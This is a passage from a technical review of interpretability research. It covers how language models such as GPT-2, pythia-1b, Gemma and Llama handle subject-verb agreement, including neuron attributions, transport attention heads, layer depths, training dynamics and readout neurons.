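The order of the two peaks fits the idea that attention first moves the subject's number and MLPs then act on it. The gap between layer 35 and the last layer is harder to reconcile with neuron lists that end in the final two layers. Causal tracing restores a whole MLP output, so it can detect a layer in which hundreds of neurons each contribute a little. It also covers every token, while the neuron search concerns the prediction of one word.

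### Curves for adjacent and separated subjects

Finlayson and colleagues mapped the effects through all the layers instead of listing the strongest neurons. They used five sizes of GPT-2, from the 6-layer DistilGPT-2 to the 48-layer XL, and Transformer-XL, another decoder, which has 18 layers. The sentences had six structures, with 300 prompts for each:

- subject next to the verb ("The athlete confuses")
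- subject next to the verb inside a relative clause ("The friend that the lawyers like")
- one adverb in between ("The kids gently admire")
- two adverbs in between ("The father openly and deliberately avoids")
- a prepositional phrase in between ("The mother behind the cars approves")
- a relative clause in between ("The farmer that the parents love confuses")

For each layer, they averaged the natural indirect effects of the 5% of neurons with the largest effects. In the two structures where the subject is next to the verb, this average rose up to the last layer. In the other four, it peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top, with a smaller peak at layer 0. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were tiny and stayed near zero after layer 0, so the patterns result from training.

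Adding a single adverb changed the curve from one shape to the other. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

The last layer may have zero effect when an adverb separates the subject from the verb because the neurons were changed at the subject position. When the subject is directly before the verb, the model predicts the verb at the subject token, so a last-layer neuron there directly affects the prediction. With an adverb in between, the model predicts the verb at the adverb instead. A last-layer neuron at the subject can't affect that prediction, so its effect must be exactly zero, whatever the mechanism for agreement. If the neurons had been changed at the prediction position, it would be strange for a single adverb, such as "gently", to remove all of the last layer's influence.

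Two other results fit this reading. In XLNet, which predicts a word at that word's own position, the effects approach zero in the last layer even when the subject is adjacent to the verb. Finlayson and colleagues also measured how much the top 5% of neurons overlapped between syntactic structures. In every size of GPT-2, the overlap grew up to the upper-middle layers and fell to almost nothing in the highest layer. If all the effects in that layer are zero for some structures, the top 5% for those structures is an arbitrary selection, so there would be little overlap.

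On this reading, a single mechanism can account for the curves. The curve for separated subjects shows where the subject's own token matters, and its upper-middle peak covers the last layers before attention heads move the subject's number to other positions. The pythia-1b circuit of Yao and colleagues has the same layout, with ten subject neurons in layers 1, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, all below the layer-13 head that carries the number to the verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and likewise reports features that detect the subject's number in early layers and features that promote verb forms in later ones.

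Taking the scores at a different token can therefore move the peak from the last layers to the middle ones. Neurons at the prediction position can still be important in the last layers, even on the same sentences for which Finlayson and colleagues measured zero there.

The exact depth varies even at the prediction position. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found that in Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers, most of one MLP's contribution to the choice of verb form came from a single neuron in layer 13, with four more layers above it.

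### Units that react to broken agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, covered far more of English grammar. They borrowed a method from neuroscience, where researchers locate the brain regions for faces, for example, by comparing responses to faces with responses to other objects. They compared seven models' responses to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in all 67 BLiMP sets. The models had 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and included GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B.

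Their units were the entries of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. They recorded each unit's activation at the last token of the sentence, ignored its sign, and computed a Welch t-statistic over the 1,000 sentence pairs in a set:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance of the activation magnitudes in each group and n is the number of sentences. Each set contained the 1% of units with the highest t, which came to 768 units in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 1,600 units each).

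The selection was fairly stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split a set in half and searched each half separately, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the set. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1%, the level expected by chance. This partly addresses the concern about BLiMP's templates, since it shows that a shared template does not by itself lead the search to the same units. Setting the selected units to zero also lowered accuracy more than zeroing random units did, though the size of the drop varied greatly between models.

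Agreement stood out from the rest of the grammar. The table gives the average share of units that two different BLiMP sets had in common:

| Type of agreement | Sets of the same type | Sets of other agreement types | Sets not about agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject-verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Reflexive | 23% | 15% | 6% |

In many other linguistic categories, such as rules about quantifiers, units overlapped little or no more within the category than outside it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues concluded that agreement is a real category for these models. The pattern partly recurred in Russian and Chinese. In Gemma 3, the average overlap with units for English agreement was 10% for Russian agreement and 2% for Chinese agreement.

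Another of their controls slightly weakens the conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that reacted to this swap overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, close to the 15% overlap between reflexives and other agreement types. Some of the sharing may therefore come from units that react to any odd or changed word. The 22% and 23% overlaps for the other two types are harder to explain this way.

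The residual stream is poorly suited to showing which layers agreement units arise in, because a difference that appears in layer 20 can reappear in every later layer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore repeated the search on what each attention block and each MLP adds to the stream. The units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, and those for reflexives were split between the first and final layers. Agreement units were mostly in MLPs.

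By contrast, units for ellipsis, quantifiers and words that need a negative or similar context (such as "ever") were concentrated in the first layers. The middle layers had few units for any kind of syntax.

These results bear on whether the scoring method causes the late peaks. The t-statistic divides by the spread of the activations, so multiplying all of a layer's outputs by ten would leave it unchanged. The larger MLP outputs of late layers therefore cannot produce the late concentration by themselves. The same procedure also placed ellipsis and quantifiers in the bottom layers, so it does not push everything towards the top. At least for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, something about the phenomenon itself seems to involve late layers.

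But the method differs from an attribution score because it measures units at the last token, when the model has already read the verb, right or wrong. A unit with a high t reacts to an agreement error, but it may not have helped the model choose "is" over "are". The final layers might differ between correct and incorrect sentences because the model expects a different continuation after an error.

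### Phrase rhythms and parts of speech

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, studied sentence structure in general and found no common depth across models for the neurons that track it. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity follows the rhythm of phrases and sentences. To do this, they joined many four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, into one long text. If the words are treated as arriving at four per second, phrases come twice a second and sentences once. A neuron that tracks phrases then has a peak at 2 Hz in its frequency spectrum, and one that tracks sentences has a peak at 1 Hz.

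An and colleagues chose the neurons in two steps. First, a neuron's rhythm had to be stronger than that of 95% of random reorderings of its own activations. The neurons that passed were spread almost evenly across the layers. Second, they compared each neuron's rhythm on the real text with its rhythm on a version with shuffled words, and kept the neurons whose difference was at least two standard deviations above the average. The neurons that remained were spread less evenly across the layers.

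With Chinese sentences, these neurons were mostly in the later layers of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, in the middle layers of GPT-2, and in the early layers of Gemma and Gemma 2. Their largest share was 27% in Gemma and 11% in Llama 2. In all six models, layers with many phrase neurons also tended to have many sentence neurons.

The late position in Llama 2 matches Niu and colleagues' lists for a model of the same family, even though An and colleagues used neither gradients nor a measure of the output. The late peak in this family is therefore less likely to come only from attribution methods. GPT-2 matches less well, since its subject-verb neurons are in the top layers and its phrase neurons are in the middle layers.

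However, the two kinds of neuron may be largely unrelated. In a sentence such as "old dogs chase cats", every second word is a noun, so a neuron that responds to nouns also has a 2 Hz rhythm. Shuffling the words destroys both the noun pattern and the phrases, so the comparison cannot distinguish neurons that respond to nouns from neurons that track phrases. Gemma's early neurons might be responding to parts of speech, which a model can often identify in its first layers. Even a neuron that tracks phrases does not necessarily affect the form of a verb.

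The method for selecting neurons can also determine which layers they are found in. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B to find neurons that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Their formula is nearly the same as that of Niu and colleagues, but they took the top 5% of neurons within each layer, and then the 100 most frequent in each layer for each part of speech. They report grammar neurons in all 32 layers, but this rule selects candidates from every layer, however low its scores are relative to other layers. Niu and colleagues compared each neuron's score with the highest in the model, so they selected none from layers with only moderate scores.

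### Does the concentration grow with size?

Finlayson and colleagues and Niu and colleagues seem to disagree about how model size affects the concentration of agreement neurons. Finlayson and colleagues found that, within the GPT-2 family, the highest average effect in any layer was always lower in larger models, and the peaks were spread over more layers. They inferred that small models concentrate agreement in fewer, stronger neurons. But the neurons that Niu and colleagues list for LLaMA-2 7B are more concentrated than those for GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. The difference remains after allowing for depth. GPT-2's last layer is a twelfth of the model and holds seven of its 15 subject-verb neurons, while LLaMA-2's last two layers are a sixteenth of the model and hold nine of ten.

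Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. An average over the top 5% of neurons falls as layers get wider, even if the mechanism stays the same. In GPT-2 Small, 5% of a layer is 38 neurons, and in GPT-2 XL it is 80. If ten neurons in a layer have an effect of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.26 in GPT-2 Small and 0.13 in GPT-2 XL. A lower curve in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that agreement has spread out. The broader peaks are better evidence, because width alone would lower a peak without broadening it.

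A list of the highest-scoring neurons has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how much the weaker neurons contribute together. As a model grows, agreement could spread over thousands of weak neurons in many layers while the few strongest remain in the last layers. Niu and colleagues found that suppressing the listed neurons had less effect in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, and suggested that each neuron matters less in a larger model, which is consistent with the other study.

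If Finlayson and colleagues did change neurons at the subject position, the studies also describe different stages of agreement. In larger models, number detection at the subject could spread over more layers, and the choice of verb form at the prediction position could move closer to the output.

The most useful comparison is between LLaMA-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger and also has 32 layers but was scored with a different measure. Niu and colleagues scored LLaMA-2's neurons by their effect on one word's probability, and nine of the ten subject-verb neurons are in layers 30 and 31. Arora and colleagues scored Llama 3.1's neurons by the logit difference, and the roughly 20 at the prediction position that would pass Niu and colleagues' cutoff are spread over layers 21 to 31. The models also differ in training and the studies used different sentences, so the measure may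 not account for the whole difference in concentration. But size cannot explain that difference, which is as large as the one that made LLaMA-2 look more concentrated than GPT-2.

Results from other models show no trend either. In GPT-2 XL, which is about twelve times the size of the smallest GPT-2, the strongest MLP effects in causal tracing were two-thirds of the way up the layers. An and colleagues found larger differences between model families than between successive versions within a family. A proper test would apply one measure at the prediction position to models of several sizes from the same family. Until someone runs it, the claim that larger models divide agreement among more neurons has better support than the claim that they concentrate it in fewer layers.

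## How the subject's number reaches the place where the verb is predicted

In "The guard near the doctors is", a decoder predicts the verb at "doctors", so an attention head has to copy the number of "guard" to that position. Until it does, no neuron at "doctors" can respond to the subject's number, however early the model encoded it at "guard".

Researchers have traced this route most closely in pythia-1b and Google's Gemma 2B. In both models, a single attention head well into the upper half of the network, called the transport head, moves most of the information about the subject's number to the position where the verb is predicted.

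### Ten neurons and one head in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues used sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. They combined 16 subject nouns, such as "guard" and "senator", with six prepositions and a second noun, which was singular in half the sentences and plural in the rest. Each sentence had a partner that differed only in the subject's number. They searched for the circuit on 400 pairs and tested it on 192 others. The logit difference averaged 3.48 in the fully trained model, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb form.

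The route starts at the subject, with ten neurons spread over layers 1 to 12. Yao and colleagues call these neurons amplifiers. They measured the neurons' activations on 447 nouns, each in singular and plural, and on 144 words that are not nouns, and found that all ten are plural detectors. One neuron in layer 9, for example, averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. The amplifiers therefore mark a singular subject only by staying inactive. This fits the model's behaviour very early in training, when it gave singular verbs higher probability whatever the subject was.

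Something below the amplifiers must produce the signal they strengthen. Yao and colleagues replaced the whole output of the layer 0 MLP with its average at the subject position. The cross-entropy of the right verb (the negative log of its probability) rose by 0.82 on the test sentences and by 0.83 on sentences from Wikipedia, so the verb's probability fell to less than half its previous value. Doing the same to the layer 5 MLP changed almost nothing. They call removing the layer 0 MLP globally destructive, leave it out of their circuit, and suggest that it may construct the number signal.

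The evidence for this suggestion is weak. They removed the first MLP only at the subject, and they measured the probability of the correct verb form without comparing it with that of the wrong form. If the model had lost only the subject's number and assigned the two verb forms equal probability, the cross-entropy would have risen by at most about 0.66. The actual rise was larger, which suggests that the first MLP also supplies other information about the noun, in which case removing it would harm many predictions unrelated to number.

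To find the transport head, Yao and colleagues intervened on each of the model's 128 heads at the prediction position and computed two measures:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

G is the logit difference on the original sentence. G_average is the logit difference when the head's output is set to its average, and G_swapped is the logit difference when the head's output comes from the partner sentence. G_partner is the logit difference on the partner sentence for the same two verbs in the same order, so it is normally negative. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping the head's output changes the logit difference as much as swapping the subject does.

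Head 7 of layer 13 had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Swapping its output alone moved the average logit difference from 3.48 to −1.25, reversing the model's preference. The next head, in layer 15, reached only 14%.

The head's output is a vector of 256 numbers, but agreement depends on almost none of that space. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction v so that swapping only the part of the vector along v has as much effect on the verb as possible. They then ablated that part alone:

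x′ = x + (x̄ · v − x · v) v

Here x is the head's output on a sentence and x̄ is its average output. The formula replaces the component along v with its average value and leaves the other 255 dimensions unchanged. This removed 71% of the logit difference, slightly more than ablating the whole head. Ablating the other 255 dimensions while keeping the component along v made agreement slightly stronger. The head therefore affects agreement almost entirely through its component along v, whose value depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

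The head takes that number from both the subject and the preposition. Swapping only what it takes from the subject had an effect of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the preposition. A substantial part of the signal must therefore move first from "guard" to "near", through some earlier head that Yao and colleagues did not identify, and then to "doctors".

Swapping the head's input from "doctors" had an effect of only 0.016. Both sentences in a pair contain the same attractor, so this swap exchanges only the information about the subject at that position. The small effect shows that "doctors" holds hardly any usable information about the number of "guard" before the head acts, but it does not show that the head ignores the attractor. How the head favours the subject's number over the attractor's own number remains an open question. It does not always succeed, since the trained model's remaining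 errors were on sentences with attractors.

### How much the circuit explains

Yao and colleagues built their circuit partly by hand. They took the neurons with high RelP scores and added some whose output pointed along the direction that carried number in the next layer. The second criterion helped because this direction changes from layer to layer as the MLPs add to the signal. They then removed three of the 21 candidates one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal mattered least. The final circuit has the ten amplifiers, the transport head, and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 that read the head's output at the prediction position.

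Setting the whole circuit to its average activations lowered the logit difference from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing its activations with those from the partner sentence lowered the difference to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. Yao and colleagues also intervened on the same head and every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 115,000 neurons. This gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, so using only the circuit's 18 neurons has nearly the same effect as using the full set.

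However, the comparison covers only one route, leaving out the first MLP, the neurons at the preposition and the weaker head in layer 15. Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. The head alone also accounts for most of the effect, so the high percentages are weaker evidence about the neurons than they seem.

The circuit does carry over to sentences that played no part in its discovery:

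| Words before the verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| The origins of Imagism (and 79 others from Wikipedia) | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed between 81% and 88% when Yao and colleagues added adjectives, put a phrase such as "At the office" in front, or used new subjects or new verbs. The exception was when an adverb preceded the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency then fell to 42%, and the swap weakened the model's preference without reversing it. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons that read the signal are specialised for predictions that follow a noun phrase, but they did not test this. The model might also use a different transport head after an adverb.

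### The same route in Gemma

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* reports a similar route in Gemma 2B for sentences such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". The evidence comes from activation patching, in which the researchers copied activations from this sentence into a run on its plural version, "The executives that embarrassed the manager".

Copying the residual stream at the subject noun had a large effect in the early layers. Higher up, the effect moved to the last token, and the attention block in layer 13 was responsible for the move. When the researchers patched individual heads at the last token, head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect. (That both models' transport heads are head 7 of layer 13 is a coincidence, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary.)

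As in pythia-1b, some of the signal passes through intermediate tokens. The tokens "that" and "embarrassed" receive information about the subject in the middle layers, and the transport head spreads its attention broadly over the context instead of concentrating on "executive". A head that collects number from several earlier tokens does not have to find the subject by itself. In both models, whatever moved the number to those tokens may already have helped select the right noun.

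The signal also lies mostly along one direction in Gemma 2B. The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's outputs. The first component clearly separated singular subjects from plural ones, in English and in Spanish. The sentence pairs were built to differ in number, which made number more likely to dominate the variation. Stronger evidence is that changing the output along this direction changes the verb.

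Two other models in the family have a corresponding head: head 6 of layer 22 in Gemma 7B and head 3 of layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, too, the first component of the head's output encodes number.

### How late the number arrives

The table gives the depth of each main transport head as the share of the model's layers below it. The ten versions of pythia-410m differ only in the random seed used for training.

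| Model | Layers | Layer of main transport head | Depth | Layers above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 16 | 13 | 81% | 2 |
| pythia-410m, ten versions | 24 | 16 to 23 | 67% to 96%, average 83% | 0 to 7 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 13 | 72% | 4 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 22 | 79% | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 19 | 73% | 6 |

In most of these models, the number arrives between 70% and 85% of the way up, usually with a few layers to spare.

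In both pythia-1b and Gemma 2B, the second most important head is in the last layer and collects number mainly from the subject noun, so a smaller part of the number information is still being moved at the end of the network. In some versions of pythia-410m, the main head itself is in one of the last two layers, which leaves almost no room for neurons to do separate output-side processing.

It is less clear where this transfer happens in GPT-2. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, patched the attention heads of the 12-layer version and found the strongest, second strongest and fourth strongest in the last layer. But the basic prompts consisted of a single name, such as "Alice", so the subject was also the last token and its number did not have to move to another position. The model also got the verb right on only 63% of these prompts. Causal tracing by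 Niu and colleagues found that attention in GPT-2 XL mattered most about halfway through the layers, but that method may also detect the transfer of other information about the noun.

No comparable study has located the transport head in LLaMA-2 7B, the model with the clearest concentration of agreement neurons in the last layers. If that head were at the same relative depth as the Gemma heads and the average Pythia head, it would be between layers 23 and 27 of 32.

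### Why scores at the prediction position must be late

Suppose a researcher scores neurons only at the prediction position, using paired sentences that differ in the subject's number. Before the transport head copies the number to this position, the residual stream there is the same for both sentences, so every neuron scores exactly zero. High scores can appear only after the transport head, even if the model identified the subject's number in its first layer. In an idealised pythia-1b with only its main transport head, every agreement neuron at the prediction position would be in the last two or three of 16 layers.

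Attributions concentrate in the last layers because researchers take the scores at the token where the verb is predicted, and the neurons at that token start to respond to number only near the top of the model. It would be wrong to infer that the model as a whole starts to process number only in those layers.

The boundary is less sharp in real models. In pythia-1b, a head in layer 7 carries a small amount of number information to the prediction position, with a necessity and sufficiency of about 6%, so some neurons between layers 7 and 13 can have small scores. The argument is also weaker for scores with a zero baseline, because a neuron can then score highly without responding to the subject's number. Many of these contributions cancel out when the output measure is a logit difference and the attractors are balanced. For instance, a neuron that responds to the attractor's number supports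 the right verb in half of the sentences and the wrong verb in the other half.

Niu and colleagues used a zero baseline and a single word's probability, so their method could have picked out neurons in early layers. But almost all the subject-verb neurons they found are in the last layers, which needs a further explanation.

The argument also gives only a lower limit on the layers where agreement neurons can appear. If the number reaches the prediction position of LLaMA-2 at about layer 24, neurons in the remaining eight layers could use it. If the agreement neurons were spread evenly over those layers, a quarter of them would be in the last two. Niu and colleagues found nine out of ten there. Token position can explain why the lower three-quarters of the model has almost no agreement neurons, but not why they are concentrated in layers 30 and 31 instead of starting at layer 24.

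### Scores at other tokens

The major studies took their scores at different tokens, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement:

| Study | Tokens scored | Layers with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Apparently the last token of the prompt | Last two, for subject-verb agreement |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Apparently the subject | Upper-middle if the verb is further on, top if it comes next |
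| Yao and colleagues | Subject, preposition and prediction position, separately | 1 to 12 of 0–15 at the subject, 14 and 15 at the prediction position (final circuit) |
| Arora and colleagues | Every token, separately | Middle at the noun, late at the last token |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Last token of the finished sentence | Final layers, for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement |

Niu and colleagues do not specify a token, but the last token of the prompt is the closest equivalent in a decoder to the masked word that Dai and colleagues used. The zero effects that Finlayson and colleagues found in the top layer suggest that they used the subject position.

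Arora and colleagues provide the best check on the argument, because they treated the same neuron at two tokens as two separate units and let all of them compete in one ranking. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", they list the 100 highest-scoring units in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Token | Units in the top 100 | Layers | Median layer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("secretaries") | 14 | 12 to 25 | 19 | 0.151 |
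| Preposition ("near") | 4 | 15 to 19 | 16 | 0.056 |
| Last token ("cars") | 82 | 18 to 31 | 29 | 0.516 |

The neurons at the subject are in the middle layers, as expected. The strongest, in layer 19, responds to plural subjects in English, and the next strongest, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. They resemble the plural detectors in pythia-1b. The four neurons at the preposition are evidence, from a third model family, that the number signal passes through the preposition before reaching the verb. Three of the four are also in the list for the subject, so the same neurons seem to respond to the signal at each token it reaches.

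The list also shows roughly where in the model the subject's number reaches the last token. Arora and colleagues used paired scores, so a neuron at the last token can score above zero only if the number has already reached that token. Their list includes four such neurons in layer 18, so some information about the number must have arrived by 56% of the way up the model, earlier than the main transport heads in Pythia and Gemma.

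But scoring every token does not remove the late peak. Of the top 100 units, 82 are still at the last token, and 46 of those are in the last three layers. If the peak came only from ignoring the subject, including it should have brought many more middle-layer neurons to the top of the list. Scoring only the last token hides an earlier stage of agreement, but in this model the individual neurons in that stage also score lower than the best late ones.

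### When the number is already at the last token

Sentences in which the subject comes directly before the verb can test this argument. In "The athlete confuses", the model predicts the verb at "athlete", so neurons in every layer at that position can respond to the subject's number. If scores were concentrated in the late layers only because the number has to be moved to the prediction position, the scores for these sentences should spread into the early layers.

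Finlayson and colleagues' curves for GPT-2 partly fit the argument, since the effects reach the last layer only when the subject and verb are adjacent. But the argument does not explain why the effects for adjacent subjects increase towards the last layers, since early neurons could also have contributed. The neuron lists by Niu and colleagues also suggest that the argument is incomplete, because GPT-2's subject-verb neurons are the same for adjacent and separated subjects, and almost all of them are in the last two layers.

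The pythia-1b circuit fails after adverbs, which also makes it less certain that a single mechanism produces both curves. If the model uses partly different neurons or heads after an adverb, Finlayson and colleagues may have been right that GPT-2 has more than one mechanism, even though a single mechanism could also produce their curves.

GPT-2's layer-0 determiner neurons fit this explanation better, since they almost disappear from the lists when an adjective follows the determiner and the model has to move the number to a later position. However, the explanation doesn't account for their scarcity with irregular nouns. Early neurons can contribute when the number is easy to access, but whether they do also depends on the words the model has to predict.

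In LLaMA-2, it makes little difference to the neurons' location whether the number is already at the token where the model makes its prediction. When the determiner directly precedes the noun, 28 of the 32 entries on Niu and colleagues' lists are in layers 30 and 31. The number does not have to move between tokens in this case, so that movement cannot explain why these neurons are in such late layers. For this model, the explanation must be either what the last layers do with the number or how the scores favour those layers.

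### The route moved during training

Yao and colleagues followed the route as it formed, using copies of the Pythia models that the developers saved throughout training. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, reaching 99% accuracy on the test pairs. At that point, two heads in layer 15, the last layer, carried most of the number information. The head in layer 13 gradually took over, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

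The table gives scores for the three heads and the strongest neuron at each token. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The neuron columns show the largest absolute RelP score across all layers.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Best neuron at subject | Best neuron at preposition | Best neuron at prediction position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
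| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

At step 2,000, the strongest neuron at the prediction position scored only a fifth as high as the strongest at the subject, but by the end of training it scored 1.7 times as high. The score grew as the number began to arrive in earlier layers, and the position argument suggests why. A transport head in the last layer leaves at most one MLP that could use what it delivers, so the head must affect the verb almost entirely by itself. Once the number arrived in layer 13, neurons in layers 14 and 15 could use it. The model, pythia-1b, could therefore get agreement right without high scores in its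 last layers.

The two changes happened together, but this does not prove that one caused the other. Neuron scores at the prediction position had already begun to rise while the layer-15 heads still dominated, and scores at the subject rose over the same period. The rise at the subject is partly due to the effect becoming concentrated in fewer neurons. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons at the subject to reach both a necessity and a sufficiency of 50%, and at the end it took about 31.

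The plural-detecting neurons at the subject were more stable than the heads. Of the 21 that sufficed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end of training. To find out which head each neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activation with and without blocking a head, and measured how much of the neuron's effect blocking the head removed. Most of the effect went through the layer-15 head early in training and through the layer-13 head later.

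The leading head does not always shift to a lower layer. Among the ten versions of pythia-410m, it stayed the same in four, was replaced by a head in a lower layer in three, by one in a higher layer in two, and by another in the same layer in one. Its average depth hardly changed, from 86% at step 2,000 to 83% at the end.

These ten models allow a test of the position argument because they share a design but differ in the layer where the number arrives. In one model, the final transport head is in layer 16 of 0–23, with seven layers above it. In another, it is in the last layer. If token position determines how early agreement neurons can appear, those at the prediction position should start several layers lower in the first model than in the second.

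## What the neurons in the last layers read and write

Once a transport head has copied the subject's number to the prediction position, neurons there can use it to favour one verb form over another. A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine which words it makes more or less likely.

### Reading a neuron through its weights

In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron multiplies the residual stream x by its input weights and puts the result through the nonlinear function GELU:

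n = GELU(x · w_in)

The activation n is large when the stream x points in the direction of w_in. The stream is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so x · w_in is also a sum, with one term for each component. If we ignore the normalisation before the MLP, we can compute how much a single attention head adds to a neuron's input. If a transport head's term is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, the neuron reads the grammatical number that the head delivers.

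On the output side, the formula for a neuron's direct contribution to the logit difference also works for a single word, with w as the neuron's row of the output matrix and v as the word's unembedding column:

change in logit = n × (w · v)

Doing this for the whole vocabulary and sorting the results gives a list of the words that the neuron raises most and lowers most. For neurons below the last layer, the list leaves out indirect effects.

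GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, so a neuron in Pythia can push strongly in only one direction. Gemma and Llama use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

n = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

The gate g is close to zero or positive, but x · w_in can have either sign, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation. This raises the scores of the words that a positive activation would lower.

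### Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* finds that neuron 2069 in layer 13 raises "are", "were" and "aren" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The transport head is in the same layer, and its output multiplied by the neuron's input weights is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The head therefore pushes the neuron toward raising the verb forms that agree with the subject.

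Suppose, for example, that the gate gives 2 and x · w_in is 1.5 for a plural subject and −1.5 for a singular one. The activation is then 3 or −3. If each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of "are" relative to "is", the neuron raises that relative logit by 1.2 after a plural subject and lowers it by 1.2 after a singular one, which supports the correct form in both cases.

The neuron separates singular and plural words imperfectly. The ten words that it raises most when negative include "gardent" (French), "sembrano" (Italian) and "continúan" (Spanish), all plural verbs. But its sign favours the correct number for the forms of "to be" and "to have" in the English and Spanish test sentences. A small boost to an Italian verb hardly matters in an English sentence, because the model is very unlikely to predict that verb anyway.

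The last layer, layer 17, contributes notably more to the choice of verb in Spanish than in English, and some of its neurons affect only non-English verbs. The paper describes one of these, neuron 1138, in detail. After a singular subject, its gate is closed and it does nothing. After a plural subject, the gate opens, the activation is negative, and the neuron promotes plural verbs in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and French.

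These verbs also include "sembrano" and "continúan". After a plural subject, neuron 2069 lowers them and neuron 1138, four layers later, raises them, so the later neuron may partly correct a side effect of the earlier one. The researchers did not test this, and neuron 1138 could equally be an independent step that selects verb forms in particular languages.

In Gemma 2B, the conversion of grammatical number into verb forms starts as soon as the number information arrives, with four layers remaining. Layers 14 to 16 also contribute, and at least three neurons in layer 16 receive different input from the transport head for singular and plural subjects. Output-side processing can therefore begin before the last two layers, so it does not fully explain why LLaMA-2's agreement neurons are concentrated there.

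### Eight readout neurons in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues measured the eight readout neurons in their pythia-1b circuit on 96 sentences with a singular subject and 96 with a plural one, such as "The guards near the doctor". The table gives each neuron's mean activation at the prediction position.

| Layer | Neuron | Singular subject | Plural subject | Effect on verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
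| 14 | 1160 | −0.06 | 2.88 | Raises plural |
| 14 | 4146 | 1.67 | −0.05 | Raises singular |
| 14 | 6888 | 0.95 | −0.11 | Raises singular |
| 14 | 6221 | −0.05 | 0.69 | Lowers plural |
| 15 | 2511 | −0.05 | 1.36 | Lowers plural |
| 15 | 3382 | −0.08 | 1.22 | Lowers plural |
| 15 | 6710 | −0.07 | 0.77 | Lowers plural |
| 15 | 2305 | 1.46 | −0.10 | Lowers singular |

Each neuron is active for one grammatical number and almost inactive for the other. Neuron 1160 raises "are", "were" and "have" and lowers "is", "was" and "has", and neuron 4146 does the reverse. Together they do what neuron 2069 does alone in Gemma. The difference probably comes from the type of MLP, since a Pythia neuron cannot reverse its effect by taking a large negative value.

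The averages also help distinguish output-side processing from late computation. If these neurons were still resolving a conflict between the subject and the attractor, a plural attractor should partly activate neuron 1160 even when the subject is singular. Half of the singular-subject sentences had a plural attractor, as in "The guard near the doctors". The neuron's mean over all singular-subject sentences was −0.06. Since GELU cannot go below −0.17, the neuron's mean on the half with plural attractors was at most about 0.05, compared with 2.88 for sentences with plural subjects.

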